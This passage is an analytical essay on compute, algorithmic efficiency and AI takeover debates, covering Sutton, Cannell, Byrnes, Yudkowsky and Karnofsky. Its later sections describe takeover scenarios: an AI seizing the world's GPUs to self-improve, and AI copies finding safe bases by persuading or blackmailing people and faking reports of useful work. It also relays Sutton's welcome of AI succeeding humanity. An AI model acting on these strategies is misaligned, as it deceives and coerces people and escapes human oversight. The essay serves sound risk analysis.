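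Brooks also objected to the energy use. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a human brain runs on 20. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, was slowing down, so he did not expect better chips to close the gap. Another reader answered that a person takes about 10,000 hours to master something while a machine trains for hours or days, so the total energy might be about the same. The arithmetic is reasonable, since 20 watts for 10,000 hours is 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks replied that 10,000 hours is the time it takes to become an expert, and that children learn many concepts in seconds that some deep-learning systems need millions of examples to learn.

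Brooks had a point about chips. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from Moore's law at 32-fold in ten years, whereas growth of 4.1 times a year comes to about 1.3 million-fold over the same period. Most of the increase must have come from other sources, presumably specialised chips and companies buying more of them and running them for longer. Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, but much of the recent growth came from spending, which can level off. The importance of energy depends on where the computer is, since a 2,500-watt computer is a serious drain on a car, but a company can connect a thousand of them to the grid.

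### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people have cited the essay as a reason to build larger language models. Sutton himself has doubts. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation. But they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote, and the internet holds a limited amount of that text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, to overtake language models, and that would be another instance of the lesson.

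Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always been possible but had always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that this was because people get locked into their first approach. Patel also pointed out that models of this kind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

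On those terms, Claude's proof the following year that VP and VNP differ is not a refutation, but it is evidence against the idea that starting from human text holds a system back everywhere. Sutton's forecast is also less certain than his account of the past. In the same interview, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not apply to the next 70 years.

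In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's long-term goal, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Both founders call synthetic data, which models generate to train other models, "a big mistake".

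Richard Sutton's aim of matching the brain's energy use is consistent with his essay *The Bitter Lesson* if the method that achieves it also improves quickly with compute. An agent that could do on 20 watts what now takes a data centre might do far more if it ran on a data centre.

### How much have algorithms improved?

Sutton's cases are anecdotes, but researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

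Their formula treats a better method as if it were a larger budget. A model with N parameters that learns from D units of text in year Y performs as if it had these larger amounts:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. The multiplier depends on the date and not on the size of the model, so a student and a giant company get the same proportional reduction in compute. On a graph of performance against compute, each new method shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the slope could change, and some of these predicted new data about as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the slope changes.

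Gundlach and colleagues trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the transformer improves faster as compute increases. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size tested, usually less than two.

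The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extended their own curves to the budgets of 2023 and arrived at a lower figure:

352 (from LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (smaller improvements) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors grow with scale and account for 88% of the total saving in logarithmic terms. With a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

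These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho said that an earlier version of the study extrapolated "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. Ho still gave the result a good deal of weight, and conceded that the 2024 estimate had wrongly assumed that every company had equally good software. The error bars on published estimates of the yearly saving run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

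Even a perfect measurement of efficiency gains would depend on the baseline chosen. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improvement, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer, because the improvement gives the same twofold saving for every model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cautions that halving times that look alike may not be comparable, because some refer to training a model and others to running one.

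Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. But they think these figures understate the value of the recipes. As models grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much research on models has gone into making larger amounts of compute usable at all. Careful data filtering, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

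Some efficiency gains therefore appear mainly at large scale, while others may shrink there, so efficiency and raw capability are not independent. A company that buys more compute can get a bigger efficiency gain from the transformer without inventing anything. A method that keeps a huge training run stable adds to raw capability even if each operation achieves no more than it used to. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse than their rivals in small tests but better in large ones. Researchers without large budgets would discard such methods.

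### Birds, brains and engines

Brooks's comparison with the brain resembles a common argument that AI rivalling the brain must be far off, because the brain learns from few examples, uses little energy and works in ways nobody fully understands. Daniel Kokotajlo argued against this in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He asks readers to suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI, the kind that could manage companies or design chips. Human brains would still look exactly as they do, because a brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and cause trouble at birth, and a childhood ten times as long would expose children to predators for longer. The brain's efficiency reflects these evolutionary pressures, so it is almost no evidence about what engineers need.

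Kokotajlo describes two ways compute can replace insight. Engineers can use it to search for a good design, or to make the design problem easier, since cruder designs work when there is power to spare. He suggests that a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip would fly if engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed with an engine 100 times as powerful, but extra power increases the number of designs that work, which makes it easier to find one.

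To check the analogy, Kokotajlo hired an assistant to collect data on the power and weight of historical engines. Power per kilogram rose over time, and aeroplanes appeared at about the time engines matched bird muscle. The Wright brothers' motor was close to that level, while human muscle at its best reaches only about a tenth of it. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but did not determine the decade in which it was invented.

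He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The assistant could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from a single species. Flight may also be an unusual case. A graph of engines can't show how long it would have taken to invent the airplane without the Wrights' experiments.

Another difficulty with using flight as an example of brute force is that power-to-weight is itself a measure of efficiency, with weight as the resource. Early aircraft could waste fuel, but they had to be light. Adding more heavy steam engines would not have helped, because the weight would have risen with the power. Brute force is easier in AI than it was in aviation because weight does not limit a data centre, so developers can add processors until they run short of money or electricity.

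Kokotajlo thinks an appeal to the brain's efficiency can still succeed, but only if it shows both that transformative AI probably needs the property in question and that developers won't work out how to get it fairly soon after their systems pass the brain in size and training time. He tries to make such an argument from data efficiency. A system that leads an army can't practice millions of times, so it may have to learn from little experience. Larger networks do need fewer examples, but perhaps not few enough. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from energy efficiency, which aircraft turned out not to need, or from flight control, which turned out to be easier than it looked.

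The two conditions leave out the case where a property is unnecessary for a capability but still affects when the capability arrives. A network that needs more examples also needs more training compute, so poor data efficiency can postpone a capability until someone can afford the extra compute.

### Judging danger from a wasteful system

A safety official who tested the learning program in the table at today's budget would probably have been reassured by its score of 36. The lesson is a reason not to rely on that score alone. The official would also need to know how the score changes with compute and how much compute the developers expect to have. The official couldn't learn either from the 125-fold gap between a car's computer and a brain.

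Scale also affects who could build a dangerous system. Epoch AI describes the worry that once leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will soon be able to afford to train such models themselves. If every new method saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, small groups would gain as much as large companies. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small groups gain much less, at least from new architectures. Better data could help them more, since Patel and Han found large savings in small models, using text collections that anyone can download.

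In all four of Sutton's cases, researchers could easily check whether a program had succeeded, and repeated sampling also works well under that condition. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and researchers can compare the output of speech and vision programs with a transcript or a label. The historical record therefore better supports forecasts about code and mathematics, where results are also often easy to check, than forecasts about politics or war.

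The lesson also doesn't establish what capable systems will do with their abilities. Sutton argued to Patel that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His four steps were that humanity has no unified government or agreed plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He encourages people to think positively about this succession. Patel agreed with all four steps but did not find them as comforting, and wanted to steer the change towards a good outcome. The history of search and learning lends some support to the third step but little to the fourth, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without gaining any resources.

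## Does the case for danger depend on AI becoming far more efficient?

In one well-known account of how AI could become dangerous, a system slightly better than its programmers rewrites its own software. The new version is better still, so it rewrites itself again, and within days or weeks it is more capable than all of humanity. Writers call this a fast takeoff, or "foom". In Sutton's history, programs improved because researchers gave them more computation. In a fast takeoff, the AI mostly gets more out of each unit of compute, so the account works only if there is a lot of waste to remove. Yudkowsky thinks there is, and his main example of waste is the human brain.

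### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

An ordinary computer gives off heat whenever it erases information. Physicists call the smallest possible amount the Landauer limit. For one bit it is:

energy = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is a physical constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than this limit, because nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out before they can fire again. He also thought the brain's software would reach less than 1% of the theoretical best.

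These claims need separate evidence. Better software can reduce the number of operations a task takes, but it can't change how much energy a given chip uses for each one.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a marketplace for rented GPUs, disputes both claims. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that the brain is already near the practical limit of efficiency for a conventional computer. A sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), gives the calculation. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. Making it half a million times more efficient would leave 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. Cannell considers this too little, because a synapse does something closer to multiplying than to flipping a switch, the result has to be reliable, and moving signals along wires also takes energy.

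Cannell's calculation is less decisive than his tone suggests. 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules is about 70 times the Landauer limit for one bit, so the limit alone doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's figure. Cannell's case depends on an engineering estimate of how much extra energy reliability and wiring require. He accepts that a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in theory use far less energy, but he expects it to be bigger, slower or much harder to build. Cannell says that he and Yudkowsky agree about the brain if Yudkowsky had reversible computers in mind.

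One commenter suggested running chips colder than a brain, since the limit falls with temperature. Another replied that refrigeration would use up the energy saved, unless the surroundings were already cold.

Cannell thinks software design is unlikely to suddenly become many thousands of times better. He argues that evolution repeatedly converged on similar circuits over hundreds of millions of years, and that researchers then found much the same solution in neural networks. He also points to video games, where programmers have usually learned to get the most out of each new machine within a few years, and where no programmer will make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari.

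This argument is weaker than the one about energy, because software has no known equivalent of the Landauer limit. Gundlach and colleagues estimated savings of about 3,400-fold since 2012, which shows that there was a lot of waste, though researchers took a decade to remove it. More may remain. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. The saving ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold, depending on the rival model and the kind of text. It applies to predicting text, before the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

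### How long would a takeoff take?

Cannell also estimates the compute needed to train a mind by treating the first 30 years or so of a human life, about 10⁹ seconds, as a training run. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the brain performs 10²³ operations in that time. Converting synaptic events into GPU arithmetic could raise this to 10²⁵. GPUs also fetch data from memory much more slowly than they calculate, so he puts the compute needed to train a human-level AI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 10²⁵.

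The brain therefore has no obvious advantage in training compute, but it learns from far less data. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 10 billion in 30 years. GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many, and GPT-4 on perhaps a thousand times as many. With the same compute, a developer can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or a model a hundredth of the size on much more data.

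These estimates put a limit on the speed of a takeoff. A better design is useless until someone trains it, so each round of self-improvement takes at least as long as a training run. Cannell assumed that the world had about a million high-end GPUs in 2023, which could together perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Suppose an AI somehow took control of all of them, and each step above human level needed ten times as much training compute as the last:

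| Compute to train a human-level AI | One step above human | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 1.3 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3.5 years |

In the lower row, an AI that seized every GPU on Earth would not get one step ahead within a week. In the upper row, it would take two steps in less than two days. Cannell allows "perhaps" three in a week, slightly more than his assumptions imply. He considers the upper row improbable because the AI would also have to acquire the chips and train across the whole world without losing much speed. Overall, he thinks a fast takeoff is "possible but unlikely".

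The table also shows that the limit depends on the number of chips. If the world has ten times as many, every entry shrinks to a tenth, even if the software hasn't improved. Cannell acknowledges that better hardware will shift his estimates, but argues that each year without a takeoff also makes the rest of civilization more capable, so an AI has to gain more to get ahead of it.

### A brain the size of a factory

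Cannell sums up his view in a formula. Leaving out a parallel version for money, it is:

total intelligence = (intelligence ÷ FLOP) × (FLOP ÷ joule) × joules

The dispute over the brain concerns the first two terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, raised the third in a comment. He wrote that even if Cannell is right about the brain, a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory" and easily outcompete humanity. Another commenter worried far more about the absolute level of intelligence than about intelligence per watt, and noted that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they are far less efficient than an antimatter bomb would be.

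Cannell conceded that one can "overcome efficiency constraints somewhat by brute force", and that energy is therefore not an especially tight limit on early human-level AI. He still considers it a tight limit on superintelligence, because an AI that can clearly overpower humanity needs more intelligence than humanity has, and that takes compute and energy.

He then asked Habryka for numbers and gave some of his own. A typical power plant produces a gigawatt, enough for a data centre with about a million GPUs. Building one in 2023 would have cost over $100 billion and used many years of Nvidia's production of its best chips. Cannell doubted that the resulting model could disempower humanity, even with 100,000 copies running.

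In the longer term, though, Cannell expects hardware to become as efficient as the brain. Since a brain uses about 10 watts, the same power plant could then run 100 million human-level minds. Habryka pointed out that this would be an enormous amount of intelligence even without any improvement on the brain. Cannell answered that matching the brain's efficiency would take enormous hardware progress. Habryka replied that the bottleneck was therefore GPU production, which energy does not limit.

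A different commenter raised a better objection to the factory. Under the usual scaling laws, a larger network also needs proportionally more data, so training compute grows with the square of the network's size. If a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a network 10,000 times as large would need 10³⁶ FLOP, far more than all the computation available to humans so far. The commenter expected smaller AIs to make human labour obsolete long before anyone could train such a network. This is a strong argument against a single giant mind, but it doesn't apply to a data centre full of copies of one model, because a developer has to train that model only once.

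In Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, the first successful AI improves itself "by rewriting its own software or by buying (or stealing) access" to vastly more hardware. Cannell, however, says that Yudkowsky's account doesn't rely on buying more GPUs, which he considers far too slow. Cannell also has a good reply to the hardware route, which is that renting or hacking even ten times as many GPUs as it took to train a leading model would be hard when those models already use a large part of the supply. But this reply depends on how many spare computers there are, not on how efficient the brain is.

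By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was mostly about speed. Cannell expects AIs to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster on far more power. He thinks that if AI causes human extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy. So the most detailed case against large efficiency gains comes from someone who still expects AI to be dangerous. Without such gains, a takeover within days is much less likely, but people could still lose control over a period of years.

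### Byrnes's gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks the sudden version will happen after all. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence. He expects it to come instead from AI with a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, and to need "frighteningly little" training compute.

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He estimates that training will take less than a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison and Cannell is right about its size, that is about 10²² FLOP, which is 100 to 10,000 times less than Cannell's own estimate for a human-level AI. They count the brain's operations differently, and Byrnes says his figure rests on "lots of opinions"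 about which computations the brain performs.

Byrnes's estimate of the research needed is also low. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence after another 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast based on language models, estimates that the same step will take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the step will take two years at most and could happen within a single training run, which he expects to last a couple of weeks. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

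Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a small genome alongside the plans for the rest of the body. Yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors survive on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports his claim about the gaming GPU, because a short design can still take a lot of computation to run. The random antenna program, for example, was only a few lines long but needed a billion tests.

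Byrnes answers several objections:

- **Someone would have found it by now.** Valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with an unusual shape. Nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a prize of $1 million.
- **Language models will get there first.** Byrnes doesn't expect them to get there at all, though he admits that he could be wrong and says that everyone will probably find out soon.
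- **Language models will discover the new method themselves.** He expected them to be useful research tools, in the same category as Google or a programming library. Even if they made the discovery, he would still worry more about what came after it.
- **Speed and copying would arrive earlier and make progress gradual.** Developers could use them to make up for an AI's other weaknesses before it reached human level. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one that would hold an AI back after its first impressive results but not before.

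The last reply depends heavily on how the new AI would learn. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, leaves them stuck near what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from its own games. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. But an AI that founds companies can't check its results as quickly as a Go program can.

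### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's example, the Riemann hypothesis, was soon proved. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

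Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it, and the proof, which took 167 years to find, confirms this. But a language model did much of the work on the proof, and Byrnes had predicted that language models would never become researchers comparable to humans. The proof is strong evidence against that prediction in mathematics. It also makes it harder to dismiss the objection that language models could discover the new method, because a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may be able to find a better learning algorithm.

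The original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was enough to settle the question, but it is not evidence that Claude is efficient. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes checks of a second version, posted five days later on 25 November, that had 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. An AI might likewise make a dangerous discovery inefficiently at first and find a more efficient way later.

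Byrnes sets a harder test than mathematics, which is for an AI to found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Results on long tasks are mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from such benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times the length found in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's.

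Both results bear on whether AI could become dangerous before anyone builds brain-like AI. They don't test whether brain-like AI would run on a gaming GPU, because nobody has built it. Language models use far more data than a person, but they have reached the frontier of mathematical research. If they do the same in messier work, a dangerous AI could arrive without the core of intelligence that Byrnes is looking for.

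### Efficiency that pays for more efficiency

Byrnes thinks a takeoff would be sudden even if AI never improved itself, whereas self-improvement is central for Yudkowsky. His phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" describes what happens when an AI works on improving its own thinking. To explain why small differences matter, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the same growth had come only from prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a process grows therefore depends on both the return from each cycle and how long a cycle takes.

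Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 10 (the base-two logarithm of 1,000), and reinvesting those 10 raises the gain by only about 0.01. In the "combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually, and growth stays roughly exponential. In the "explosion", each improvement makes the next one come sooner. To support the explosion, Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence were not exponentially harder. He admits this is very oversimplified.

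A simple model shows what separates these cases. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Let A be the software's efficiency, meaning the research work it does per FLOP, and let H be the compute available each month, which stays fixed. Then:

months until A doubles ≈ work needed for the doubling ÷ (A × H)

After each doubling, the same computers do twice as much research. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling needs more work, say d times as much as the last. It therefore takes d ÷ 2 times as long. Progress speeds up if d is less than 2 and slows down if d is more than 2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

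| d | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

The last row matches Naam's assumption that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence.

In this model, efficiency is the quantity that grows, and the dispute over waste is about when that growth has to stop. If the software could become half a million times more efficient, its efficiency could double about 19 times. In the top row, all of those doublings would happen within four years, most of them in the last few months. If only a tenfold gain were possible, growth would stop after two and a half years, before it became very fast. Doubling H would halve every time in the table, but it wouldn't move anyone to a different row, because more computers can speed up progress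 but can't by themselves make it self-reinforcing.

### Experiments need compute

The model assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking and two months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant but doesn't speed up the experiments, the project still takes two months, so research speeds up sixfold at most. Cannell raises a version of this objection by estimating how long each training run takes.

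Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which weakens the objection. Some experiments are also easy to automate. Patel and Han found that better data accounted for most of the efficiency gains in their small models. They relay a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. Each comparison would still require compute, however.

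In 2025 the research organisation Forethought asked whether automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone, with no new hardware. Past rates of software progress are one source of evidence, but companies achieved them while they were also adding computing hardware. If some improvements work well only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, some of that progress might stop without more hardware.

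Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text might raise compute efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who compares old and new methods at the larger scale will attribute the full 4-fold gain to software, although researchers limited to the smaller scale would have gained only 10%.

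Davidson, who works at Forethought, accepts that this weakens the case for a software explosion but guesses that the effect is small. He thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, and their compute doesn't grow much in that time. With his invented figures, the saving grows by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that comes to about 4% a quarter. His guess may well be right, but it depends on how companies keep their internal records. He asks them to publish the data.

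### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months to November (0.12) than in the three years before the change (0.07).

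The start of a feedback loop might look like this, but loss falls for other reasons too. Loss measures raw capability, and a company can lower it with better methods or more compute. Scaling laws allow a rough estimate of the combined change. For small changes, the fall in loss is proportional to the logarithm of the growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. The estimate depends heavily on how fast effective compute was growing before. If it had been growing threefold a year, a fall 7.1 times as fast would mean growth of about 2,400-fold a year, which no company could achieve by buying chips. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold.

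OpenAI's progress in pretraining seems to have been very slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this reading, both efficiency and compute jumped without AI having to improve itself. This explanation is at least as plausible as a feedback loop, since the change coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming together.

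The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes a similar curve for Anthropic. Broader indexes of what finished models can do show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the mismatch. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, so a model that predicts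 text better may not gain as much from having room to work through a problem.

Those indexes did speed up earlier, and some people attribute the more recent change to AI agents that help with research. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). On one index, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training a year later. No one credits coding agents for OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

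If there is a feedback loop, progress should keep speeding up even when the training budget stays the same. If OpenAI published how much compute it used to train each of its 13 models, outsiders could check whether the loss fell faster than the extra compute would explain, and whether the unexplained part of the drop grew from one model to the next.

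## Would a takeover need an efficient system, or only a large one?

A takeover would be a contest for control, and the more efficient side doesn't always win. In the debate over Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, one reader proposed measuring optimization power by such contests. By this measure, if two agents with incompatible goals share a world and it reliably ends up the way the first one wants, the first has more power. The reader added that money or extra computers can raise an agent's power without any new idea.

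Another reader objected that contests don't always produce a ranking. A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, as may happen among predators, so no single score would predict every result. This is a problem for a general measure of power, but it matters less for a takeover, where the only relevant contest is between some group of AI systems and the people trying to stop them. On this view, AI systems that waste 99% of their compute and still win are the more powerful side, so only their total optimization counts.

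### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-known argument from quantity in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes that an AI can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer and, for the sake of argument, that AI systems work together against humanity. Many earlier accounts relied on an AI far cleverer than people, which could invent new weapons, hack any computer and manipulate anyone. Karnofsky thinks such an AI is possible but that the danger doesn't depend on it.

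His numbers come from the gap between the cost of making an AI and the cost of running it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of work

The compute used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies of the system for a year. Karnofsky says this is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

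The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took three months, the machines used for training could run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute training takes. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the top of that range, using Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, the training compute would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. Inefficient training therefore makes the AI population larger, because a developer who needed more computers to train a system still has them when training ends. An AI trained with less compute would start with fewer copies, although other companies' data centres could run more.

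People could switch off the servers as long as they could find them, so Karnofsky expects the AI copies to look for a safe base first. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or keep working on a company's own servers while faking reports of useful work. He admits this part is speculative.

### Hardware divided by the cost of each agent

The size of the population follows from a simple division:

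agents running at once = available compute per second ÷ compute per second for each agent

Cannell's figures imply that a high-end GPU of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Leaving aside limits on memory and on the connections between chips, that gives:

| Hardware | Each agent needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GPUs | 1 agent | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 GPUs | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
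| 1 million GPUs | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

Making each agent 100 times as efficient has the same effect as buying 100 times as many GPUs, and the two gains multiply. A developer with enough money can therefore choose either. The table also helps explain why Cannell and Karnofsky disagree. Cannell doubted that 100,000 copies could disempower humanity, while Karnofsky had several hundred million in mind.

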